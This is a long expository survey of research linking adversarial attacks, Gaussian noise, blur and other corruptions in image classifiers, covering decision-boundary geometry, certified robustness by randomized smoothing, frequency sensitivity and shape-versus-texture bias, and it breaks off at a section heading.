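Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest attack on a picture with the amount of random noise that changes its label. Suppose the boundary where the label changes is flat and lies at distance r from the picture. The smallest attack goes straight towards the boundary and has length r. A change in any other direction must be longer, because only a fraction c of its length counts towards reaching the boundary, so it needs a length of r / c to get there.

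A direction in a space of d dimensions has d components, and their squares add up to 1. In a random direction no component is favoured, so each square averages 1/d, and c is typically about 1/√d. This gives the rule:

length of random noise ≈ √d × r

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the factor is about 388. For an MNIST digit it is 28. By this rule, noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.6 to match the digit attacks of 2013, which is more than the whole range from black to white. (Noise of 0.3 already caused about 5% errors on those digits, presumably because some of them lay much closer to a boundary than the average.)

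Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can use only m random directions but may combine them freely. On average, these directions contain a fraction m/d of the squared length of the smallest attack, so the change needed falls from √d to √(d/m) times the length of that attack. If m is 1% of d, the change needs to be only ten times as long as the smallest attack, and it may still be invisible in a detailed photograph.

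They tested this second rule on four combinations of network and image set, with 1,000 pictures for each. The measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones, even when m was only a hundredth of d. In one example, random noise had to be plainly visible before a network called a cauliflower an artichoke, but a change built from ten random directions had the same effect and was much fainter. In another, they hid faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a picture, and the network labelled it "pineapple". The words weren't random directions, so the theory doesn't strictly cover this example.

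### How flat the boundary has to be

Real boundaries curve, and curvature matters more for noise than for attacks because noise moves the image much further. Noise of length √d × r moves the image mostly parallel to the boundary. If the boundary curves like a sphere of radius R, it departs from a flat surface by about d × r² / (2R) over that distance. The rule for flat boundaries holds only if this departure is small compared with r, so R must be much larger than d × r / 2.

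A theorem by Fawzi and colleagues specifies how flat the boundary between two classes must be for this to hold. At each point on the boundary, they find the largest ball that touches it there and fits entirely on one side, and they measure curvature by the radius of the smallest of these balls. Suppose an attacker can use m random directions out of d, and the smallest unrestricted attack has length r. When m is large, the radius must be at least about 5 × (d/m) × r. The smallest attack within those directions is then between roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times √(d/m) × r in length. With 1% of the directions, the radius has to be 500 times r. For a single random direction in a 224-by-224 photograph, it has to be more than 750,000 times r.

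Nobody has confirmed that real networks meet the strictest version of this condition. Fawzi and colleagues judged the curvature too hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional slices. The boundaries in the slices were nearly straight, except where the boundaries of two classes met. The curvature they estimated from the slices satisfied the condition for m equal to a thousandth of d, which still leaves an attacker about 150 directions in which to change a photograph.

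Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the boundaries more directly on CIFAR-10 images. They searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, and it usually stayed short in directions between those they had found. This supports the earlier evidence from digits that such errors aren't confined to tiny, isolated regions.

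The curvature measurements partly support treating the boundaries as flat. The boundaries curved much less along random directions, which mostly determine the effect of random noise, than along the directions an attack would use. But they curved in some directions at every point examined, so flatness is an approximation. Adversarial training flattened the boundaries and moved them farther from the images. The training method affected both distance and curvature far more than the network's design or its accuracy on clean images did.

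### From an error rate to a distance

Measuring a network's error rate under noise only requires adding noise to pictures and counting mistakes. Ford and colleagues used that rate to predict how far away the nearest error is.

Take a picture at distance D from a flat boundary and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. However many pixels the picture has, that part is a single random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when the number exceeds D. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a number from a standard bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, falls below t. The error rate μ is then:

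μ = Φ(−D / σ)

Solving for the distance gives:

D = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so it turns a probability back into a position on the curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is about 0.23 from the picture.

The noise changes an image much more than an attack needs to. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the typical length of this noise is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. At that length, one random change in a hundred causes an error, yet an attacker needs a change less than a twentieth as long. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, and the attacker would not have this advantage.

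The formula also connects the two papers. Noise √d times as long as the smallest attack has σ equal to D, so it crosses a flat boundary in about 16% of draws.

Lowering the error rate moves the boundary away only slowly:

| Error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 0.48 |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |

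Cutting a network's error rate under noise by a factor of ten thousand, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only doubles the smallest change an attacker needs. Ford and colleagues note that changes shorter than 5 are almost invisible in an ImageNet photograph. Even under noise of σ = 0.6, a network with flat boundaries would need an error rate below one in 10¹⁵ to keep all errors further away than that. The network they trained on noise of that strength still misclassified about 40% of noisy test photographs.

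### Testing the flat rule on real networks

For each test picture, Ford and colleagues found the noise strength at which the network erred on 1% of random draws of the noise. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss. They tested networks with ordinary training and with noise training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training.

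Most results lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its errors were further away than predicted. The attacks are therefore about as small as expected for networks that make this many mistakes under noise, and explaining them doesn't require strangely shaped pockets. This revises the 2013 account by Szegedy and colleagues, who compared the pockets to the rational numbers.

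The agreement holds for medians over groups of 50 pictures, but single pictures can deviate widely. For example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, and an attack allowed to produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for poodle. An attack can miss the nearest error, so all the measured distances are upper limits.

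### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The flat rule is an approximation that works on the networks tested. Ford and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds for every classifier, whatever the shape of its decision boundaries.

It belongs to a family of results about shapes with the least possible edge. On a flat field, the circle encloses a given area with the shortest fence. The Gaussian version replaces area with the probability that a noisy copy of a picture lands in a set, and replaces the fence with a rim, meaning all points within some distance ε of the set. Among all sets with the same probability, the one with the smallest rim is everything on one side of a flat surface. Any other error set of equal probability has at least as many noisy copies close to it:

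share of noisy copies within ε of an error ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε / σ)

The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error can't exceed −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ), the same expression as before, where μ is the error rate. With an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 95% lie within 0.40.

The theorem covers attacks on noisy pictures, but most research on attacks starts from clean ones. Suppose a classifier correctly labels every image within a distance of 5.7 from a clean CIFAR-10 picture and mislabels every image farther away. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.7 in about 1% of draws, so the error rate is about 1%. The typical noisy copy is only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture is 5.7 from one. The theorem therefore allows a network to err under noise and still resist every small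 attack on clean pictures. Measurements of network boundaries, rather than the theorem, show that real networks don't behave this way.

Ford and colleagues found that all five networks came close to the theorem's limit on noisy pictures. A network near the limit can improve only by making fewer errors under noise. They conclude that the adversarially trained network gained its robustness mainly in this way.

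Reducing errors under noise is difficult. A network trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

The same mathematics can also protect a classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier on top of an existing network. To label a picture, it makes many noisy copies, runs each one through the network and returns the most common label. If the network gives this label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no attack shorter than the following radius can change the answer:

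radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

With only two classes, this simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). If 99% of the copies get the same label at σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.23. The smoothed answer can't change within that distance, even if the network's boundaries are not flat. In the earlier example, 0.23 was also the distance to the nearest error for an ordinary network with a flat boundary.

An attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the length of the attack. The proof relies on the worst case. Of all networks that give the label to 99% of the original cloud, the one that gives it to the fewest shifted copies has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even that network gives the label to more than half of the shifted copies as long as the shift is shorter than 0.23.

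The table gives the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet, with the best noise strength for each radius. A picture counts towards the guaranteed accuracy if the answer is correct and no attack within the radius can change it.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Guaranteed accuracy | Noise strength σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
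| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change 1,000 pixels by about 8 of 255 brightness levels each. Larger radii need stronger noise, which hides more of the picture. Computing the probabilities exactly isn't feasible for a neural network, so the method estimates them from random samples. The guarantee therefore holds with a very high probability, which the user can choose. At the time, this was the only guarantee against attacks that researchers had gotten to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

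### Does training against one help with the other?

If attacks and noise cause errors for the same reason, a remedy for one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five severity levels. The noise training used noise strengths of up to 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
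| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | 77.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions except Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

The prediction holds well for noise. Adversarial training raised accuracy on noisy images by 15 to 24 points, although the network had never trained on random noise. Conversely, noise training made networks somewhat harder to attack, though less so than adversarial training did.

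Adversarial training was better than noise training on every kind of blur. Compared with ordinary training, it greatly improved accuracy under glass blur but slightly reduced it under defocus and motion blur. The gain on glass blur fits the observation by Mintun and colleagues that glass blur acts like noise.

Adversarial training and noise training both made accuracy much worse on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes. At the strongest contrast setting, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% with adversarial training and to 19.4% with noise training. The experiments on image frequencies may explain these losses.

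One digit network broke the pattern even for noise. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small attacks on MNIST, but under Gaussian noise of 0.3 it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut of cutting off pixel values, which Mu and Gilmer also pointed to. The formula doesn't apply to such a network because its boundary is far from flat.

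The link also gives researchers an easy way to test proposed defences. Several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had seemed to work only because they hid the information that standard attacks use to find errors. Ford and colleagues found that none of them lowered the error rate under Gaussian noise. A defence that moved the boundaries away from the images should have lowered that rate, unless it worked like the digit network.

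### One phenomenon or two?

Ford and colleagues regard attacks and errors under noise as two signs of the same weakness. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, reached the opposite conclusion for corruptions in general. They trained networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and dogs, and tested them on photographs altered in ten ways. They scored each network by dividing its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss.

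| Change to the picture | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Partly hidden object | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Shifted picture | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

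The individual rows show large gains on noise and blur, but losses elsewhere cancel them out, so the mean is the same for both. Laugros and colleagues infer from the equal means that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but independence would mean no effect in any row. With a different choice of ten changes, the mean could have gone up or down.

In the reverse test, training a network on all ten changes, including Gaussian noise, raised its mean score to 0.97, but attacks that used full knowledge of the network still defeated it almost every time. The flat rule predicts this result, even though it seems to contradict the idea of a shared cause. Even the weakest of these attacks moves a photograph of the usual size by about 2. For a flat boundary to lie that far away, the error rate under noise of σ = 0.1 would have to be below one in 10⁸⁰. Training that leaves a few errors per hundred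 pictures can't protect against attacks of this size, even if it moves the boundary somewhat.

The strength of the attacks used in training explains another part of the disagreement. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, noticed that earlier studies had often taken ready-made robust networks, which had trained against fairly strong attacks. In their own tests on CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training reached 74.6%. Training against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to eight brightness levels, the usual setting, reached 73.8%. When the limit was a single level, accuracy rose to 82.7%. Strong attacks in training reduce accuracy on clean pictures, and the loss carries over to corrupted ones. (Ford and colleagues had seen a gain even with a network trained at the usual strength. Kireev and colleagues put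 the difference down to another network design and other training settings.)

Training against attacks with an L2 length of at most 0.1 did slightly better, at 83.4%. Most of the corruptions move a picture more than ten times as far. But under Ford and colleagues' formula, moving a flat boundary from 0.13 to 0.23 away from the picture lowers the error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 from 10% to 1%, so even a margin this small can matter. Kireev and colleagues suspect that something similar happens with other corruptions, though they have no proof.

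They also found a weakness in noise training that adversarial training doesn't share. In a space with thousands of dimensions, all noise of a given σ has nearly the same length. If every CIFAR-10 training picture has noise with σ = 0.05, they all lie about 2.8 from their clean originals. A network trained this way had its lowest loss near that noise strength, and its loss rose for weaker and stronger noise. Leaving half of the training pictures clean largely fixed this. Noise training then reached 85.0% accuracy on the corrupted pictures, although the test noise partly matched the training noise.

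Weak adversarial training also has limits. Even when Kireev and colleagues trained with the weakest attacks they tried, accuracy fell on images with fog or altered contrast. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the overall gain in accuracy was smaller, about one point (from 47.5% to 48.4%).

More support for a common cause comes from a task with almost unlimited data. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 66 million drawings of curves and trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. The program that draws the curves can also compute the correct answer for any of them. The network classified 98.75% of new drawings correctly, but an attack of length 0.15 on the pixels reduced its accuracy to 12.86%.

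Training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 removed about 90% of the errors that such attacks caused. The remaining errors were mostly on hard drawings, where a small change to the curve would change the correct answer. This roughly matches the flat rule, under which an error rate below 3% with that noise puts the boundary more than 0.15 away. However, Kindermans and Staats report that the remedy becomes harder to achieve as the number of dimensions grows, and no collection of photographs has labels this plentiful and exact.

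Recent work on larger models adds little to this question, partly because "attack" has a different meaning there. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models under what they call black-box attacks, which include random changes and the corruptions of ImageNet-C but not small changes calculated to fool a particular model. Ten times as much training data was associated with a failure rate about three points lower. Because that finding concerns corruptions and other visible changes, it doesn't indicate how the same models would fare against the attacks of 2013.

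The evidence so far supports Ford and colleagues on Gaussian noise. A network that misclassifies noisy versions of an image almost always makes errors close to the clean image too, and pushing those errors farther away also reduces the errors under noise. For corruptions as a whole, Laugros and colleagues are right that robustness to attacks can't replace testing on the corruptions themselves, because it can come with large drops in accuracy on fog and contrast.

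### Why the theorem doesn't cover blur

The isoperimetric inequality requires random changes that spread equally in all directions around one picture. A given blur turns a picture into exactly one other picture, which the network labels either correctly or incorrectly. If a network mislabels 30% of blurred photographs, that rate is measured across different photographs. It doesn't measure how much of the space around any one of them the network mislabels, so there is no error rate to put into the formula.

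A mistake on a blurred image shows that an error exists at the distance the blur moved the image. In CIFAR-10-C, according to Kireev and colleagues, that distance averages 0.43 for the mildest defocus blur and 2.98 for the strongest. But an error 2.98 away in one particular direction is weak evidence about whether there are errors closer to the original image. Gaussian noise of similar length is informative because it samples every direction and most of its length runs parallel to the decision boundary.

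Distance alone is also a poor guide to how much corruptions with a visible structure reduce accuracy. The strongest brightness change in CIFAR-10-C moves pictures further than the strongest fog does (12.95 against 10.20), yet fog reduces accuracy far more. The harm depends on which features of the picture the change removes or distorts. *Suppress and Diversify* argues that fog and blur look like changes in meaning inside a network, and that researchers still poorly understand which features survive them.

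Only experiments can therefore show whether attacks and blur are linked. Adversarial training helped with blur in tests by Laugros and colleagues but gave mixed results in tests by Ford and colleagues. Even noise and blur aren't interchangeable, since Gao and colleagues found in 2026 that training on one barely changed a network's accuracy on the other.

Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker can also choose motion blur that makes a network err while the picture still looks as if the camera or the object had moved. Such a picture is an adversarial example even though the change is large and looks natural.

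## Which image frequencies networks depend on

In some experiments, training with noise raised accuracy on blurred pictures, although noise and blur look very different. It also lowered accuracy on pictures with fog or low contrast. Much of this pattern makes sense in terms of spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across a picture.

### Coarse and fine waves

The Fourier transform is a calculation that splits a digital picture into a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes with its own direction, position and strength. A wave's frequency is its number of light-dark cycles per pixel, or across the whole picture. Low frequencies carry coarse structure, such as a bright sky above dark ground, while high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur, and make edges sharp. The finest stripes a pixel grid can hold alternate between light and dark at every pixel, which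 is half a cycle per pixel. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is 112 cycles across.

The short blur with weights ¼, ½ and ¼ turns a row that alternates between 40 and 200 into a uniform 120, so the finest stripes vanish. Wide stripes change only at their borders. Gaussian blur has the same effect in a smoother form. It leaves every wave in place but multiplies its strength by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

where σ is the width of the blur in pixels and f is the frequency in cycles per pixel. With σ = 2, 45% of a wave's strength survives at 0.1 cycles per pixel, but less than 1% at 0.25.

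Gaussian noise is, on average, equally strong at all frequencies if each pixel's error is independent of its neighbours' (white noise). Photographs are much stronger at low frequencies. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) note in *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models* that the strength of photographs falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is frequency. Noise therefore obscures the weaker fine detail first. The last column of the table assumes noise exactly as strong as the photograph at 0.1 cycles per pixel.

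| Cycles per pixel | Cycles across 224 pixels | Strength left after blur with σ = 2 | Strength of photograph relative to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.2 | 99% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 82% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 45% | 1 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 112 | almost 0 | 0.2 |

Blur removes fine detail and noise obscures it, but both leave the coarse structure intact. A network that relies on coarse structure should therefore perform better on blurred and noisy images.

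### Adding one frequency at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, first showed that networks can classify images using either the lowest or the highest frequencies alone. They trained and tested networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs. A network got more than 30% right when only the lowest frequencies were left and the photographs looked like blobs of colour. Another got more than 50% right when only the highest were left and people could see almost nothing. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a poor lens would remove it.

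One study tested which frequencies a trained network is sensitive to by adding a single wave to each test image and recording the error rate. It repeated this on CIFAR-10 for waves of every frequency and direction, each with an L2 norm of 4. The results are plotted as a heat map, where each point is one wave and its colour shows the error rate. The lowest frequencies are in the centre.

The map of an ordinary network showed few errors in a small central area and many everywhere else. Noise training and adversarial training both cut errors sharply at the higher frequencies, but they also shrank the low-error area in the centre. A test with random noise confined to one range of frequencies showed the same pattern. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained and adversarially trained networks when the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, but those two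 did far better with high-frequency noise. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that a network's sensitivity to different frequencies depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

Yin and colleagues then subtracted each clean picture from its corrupted version and measured the frequencies in the difference. For noise and many kinds of blur, the difference was weighted more toward high frequencies than photographs are, while fog and contrast changes mostly affected low frequencies. This matches the gains and losses that Ford and colleagues had found with noise training and adversarial training.

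Such a match is only a correlation, but Yin and colleagues also controlled the frequencies directly. They trained networks with a fixed filter in front that removed either the high or the low frequencies from every picture. The table gives the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities.

| Pictures | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% |
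| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 90.6% | 74.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 60.0% | 36.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

The low-pass filter improved accuracy on blur and noise but reduced it on fog and contrast, much as noise training does. Across all corruptions, it raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 83.0%, and noise training raised it to 82.9%.

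On ImageNet, the high-pass filter even raised accuracy under fog (from 57.2% to 64.6%) and low contrast (from 44.5% to 49.1%), but made defocus blur more damaging. The low-pass filter raised accuracy under defocus blur from 50.2% to 58.0%, and noise training raised it to 52.9%. This supports a frequency explanation for why noise training improved accuracy under defocus blur for Rusak and colleagues. But under Gaussian noise, the low-pass filter raised accuracy only from 44.9% to 49.0%, while noise training raised it to 69.6%, so a network that trains on noise must learn more than to ignore fine detail.

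### Where the frequency explanation fails

Frequencies alone don't explain how well a network handles fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", low-frequency random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to single low-frequency waves but much worse on simulated fog. At the strongest fog setting, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies without losing much information, but not low ones, because photographs have most of their strength in the low frequencies. Fog noise also copies only the strength of fog's waves, not how they line up to form a haze.

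The explanation is incomplete for contrast too. Cutting contrast to 40% reduces the amplitude at every frequency by 60%. The change looks like a low-frequency one only because photographs are mostly low-frequency, and a network that relies on fine detail loses the same share of its signal as one that relies on coarse patterns. Perhaps noise training teaches a network to give less weight to faint patterns, and low contrast makes every pattern faint, but these experiments don't test that.

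The trade-off isn't inevitable. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of transformations, raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86.1%, with 94.6% under fog and 95.3% under low contrast. Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. But accuracy under pixelation fell slightly, and the heat maps showed that the network had become more fragile at some frequencies. Yin and colleagues advised researchers to look for "new blindspots" that a remedy creates.

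Yin and colleagues found that adversarial changes against an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Many researchers had assumed that such changes consist mainly of high frequencies, and some had proposed JPEG compression as a defence for that reason. After adversarial training, the changes shifted towards low frequencies. An ordinary network makes errors when waves of almost any frequency are added to an image, so an attacker who can't use high frequencies can use others. On ImageNet, some single waves with a norm of 24 reduced accuracy to less than 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures. Such a wave has the simple structure of a corruption, and an attacker can use it without knowing the network's weights.

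### Texture and shape

Dodge and Karam had guessed in 2016 that blur does so much harm because it removes texture. To test whether networks rely on texture at all, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 mixtures of shape and texture like the cat with an elephant's skin. This is known as the cue-conflict test. Its score, shape bias, leaves out every answer that matches neither object:

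shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose shape over texture 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Even when asked to go by texture, people chose shape in a substantial share of cases.

The researchers then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. To check that the local texture was gone, the researchers used networks that process only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Such a network had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ordinary photographs and 10.0% on stylised ones.

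The table shows what this did for robustness. The blur and noise columns give the corruption error, where lower is better.

| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy on clean photographs | mCE | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7% | 79.8% | 74.7% |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 88.8% |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3% | 66.2% | 69.6% |

Training on both ordinary and stylised pictures lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions, which Geirhos and colleagues attributed to the network's use of shape. But the network trained only on stylised pictures, which had an 81% shape bias, did worse under defocus blur than the network trained on ordinary pictures. They suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges. An outline is part of an object's shape, but high frequencies make it crisp, so shape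 isn't the same as low frequency. A network that relies on outlines instead of texture may still need the detail that blur removes. The loss of texture therefore can't be the only reason blur does harm.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested the effects of shape and style separately. They trained networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using line drawings that a program had extracted from the photographs. Of 400 cue-conflict pictures, the ordinary network classified 63 by shape, one trained with stylised pictures 144, and one trained with line drawings 155. Only the stylised pictures considerably improved robustness to corruptions. The most robust network was trained on stylised drawings overlaid with the original photographs. The overlay restored the texture and greatly reduced the network's shape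 bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles work as data augmentation and that the shape bias is a by-product. This is stronger evidence than the 2018 result, in which shape bias and variety had increased together.

The cue-conflict test itself has also drawn criticism. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the test's pictures have the misleading texture in the background as well as on the object, which favours texture answers from a network that adds up evidence from the whole picture. Human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured what share of its accuracy each observer kept.

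| Change to the picture | People | ResNet-50, basic training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed, edges kept | 98% | 80% | 95% |
| Cut into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled | 97% | 83% | 96% |
| Cut into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled | 76% | 28% | 76% |

They conclude that networks rely mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and that better training reduces this dependence. With a modern training procedure, ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the finer shuffled grid. Their evidence against reliance on texture is weaker, because their smoothing left about half of the high-frequency energy in place, and ResNet-50 still lost ten times as much accuracy as people did. Texture also matters more for some tasks, such as classifying aerial photographs, where networks lost a lot of accuracy when the texture was smoothed.

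### A training diet that includes blur

Networks may depend on fine detail because they are trained on ordinary photographs, so training them on blurred ones might reduce that dependence. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight convolutional networks on three mixtures of pictures. The first contained only sharp pictures. In the second, 69% of the pictures were sharp and the rest imitated the blur that people see as their eyes move between near and far objects. The third, which had the strongest blur, had equal shares of sharp pictures and pictures with blurs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, to imitate the loss of resolution towards the edge of vision. By the formula for Gaussian blur, a blur of 8 pixels halves the strength of a wave with only about five cycles across the picture.

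The more blur the networks trained on, the lower the frequencies to which their internal units responded best. Networks trained on the strongest mixture classified more than 60% of cue-conflict pictures by shape. Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 corruptions, including all the kinds of pixel noise, but the strongest mixture didn't help with fog, snow or low contrast. Yin and colleagues' account predicts this pattern. Blur training also raised accuracy under one weak attack from 4.5% to 12.0%, though the networks were still easy to fool.

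Gao and colleagues, by contrast, had found that training on blur barely changed a transformer's accuracy under noise. They started with a network already trained on ordinary photographs, whereas Jang and Tong trained theirs from scratch. A network that sees blur from the start may never depend on fine detail, but no experiment covered here compares the two procedures directly.

It is also uncertain whether training on blurred images improves shape recognition. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports that networks trained on both sharp and blurred images tolerated blur almost as well as people but improved little or not at all at recognising overall shape. The networks seemed to extract features common to both kinds of image, without combining coarse and fine information as the human visual cortex does.

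### The band of frequencies that people use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used the same test to measure which frequencies people and networks depend on. They turned ImageNet photographs grey, cut their contrast to 20% and added noise confined to one octave (a doubling of frequency). For each of seven octaves, they found the noise strength at which a person's or network's accuracy fell to 50%. If weak noise in an octave is enough to do this, the person or network depends on that octave.

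The 14 people depended on a band of frequencies one octave wide, from about 28 to 56 cycles per picture. Earlier experiments had found an equally narrow band for letters and striped patterns. The 76 networks had bands 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise at some frequencies disturbed the networks but not people.

In a picture 224 pixels wide, the human band runs from 0.125 to 0.25 cycles per pixel. A blur with σ = 2 leaves only 29% of a wave's strength at the lower end and under 1% at the upper end, yet people recognise many pictures with that much blur. The band therefore shows which noise interferes with people's recognition, not which frequencies they need. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise to a band and removing the band give different results in people.

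Networks with narrower bands tended to have a stronger shape bias. The band's width, centre and noise sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the differences in shape bias between networks. They also accounted for 66% of the differences in resistance to attacks among adversarially trained networks, but here the more resistant networks had wider bands. Those networks differed only in the strength of their adversarial training, so that training probably widened the band. Subramanian and colleagues left open whether the width of the band affects robustness, though they suggested that networks with narrower bands might be more robust.

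Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, ran an experiment that could answer this question for attacks. They started with networks from an earlier project that had been trained to imitate activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them harder to attack. Across these networks and their controls, resistance to attacks correlated almost perfectly with reliance on the human band (rank correlation 0.98). It also correlated with reliance on very low frequencies (0.87).

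Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to favour particular frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training pictures, they kept one band intact and scrambled the positions of all the other waves, so that only the intact band still showed the object. The networks shifted towards the chosen band, but those that favoured the human band, alone or together with low frequencies, became easier to attack than ordinarily trained networks. Those that favoured only low frequencies became slightly harder to attack, although their frequency use had changed far more than that of the brain-trained networks. The correlation of 0.98 therefore wasn't causal. They think that the shift in frequencies is a side effect of learning representations more like the brain's.

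Their result concerns attacks and doesn't contradict the filter experiments on blur and noise, where changing the frequencies did change the accuracy. But it shows that a correlation between frequency use and robustness proves little, and most of the evidence linking shape bias to the human band is correlational.

### Blurring pictures only at test time

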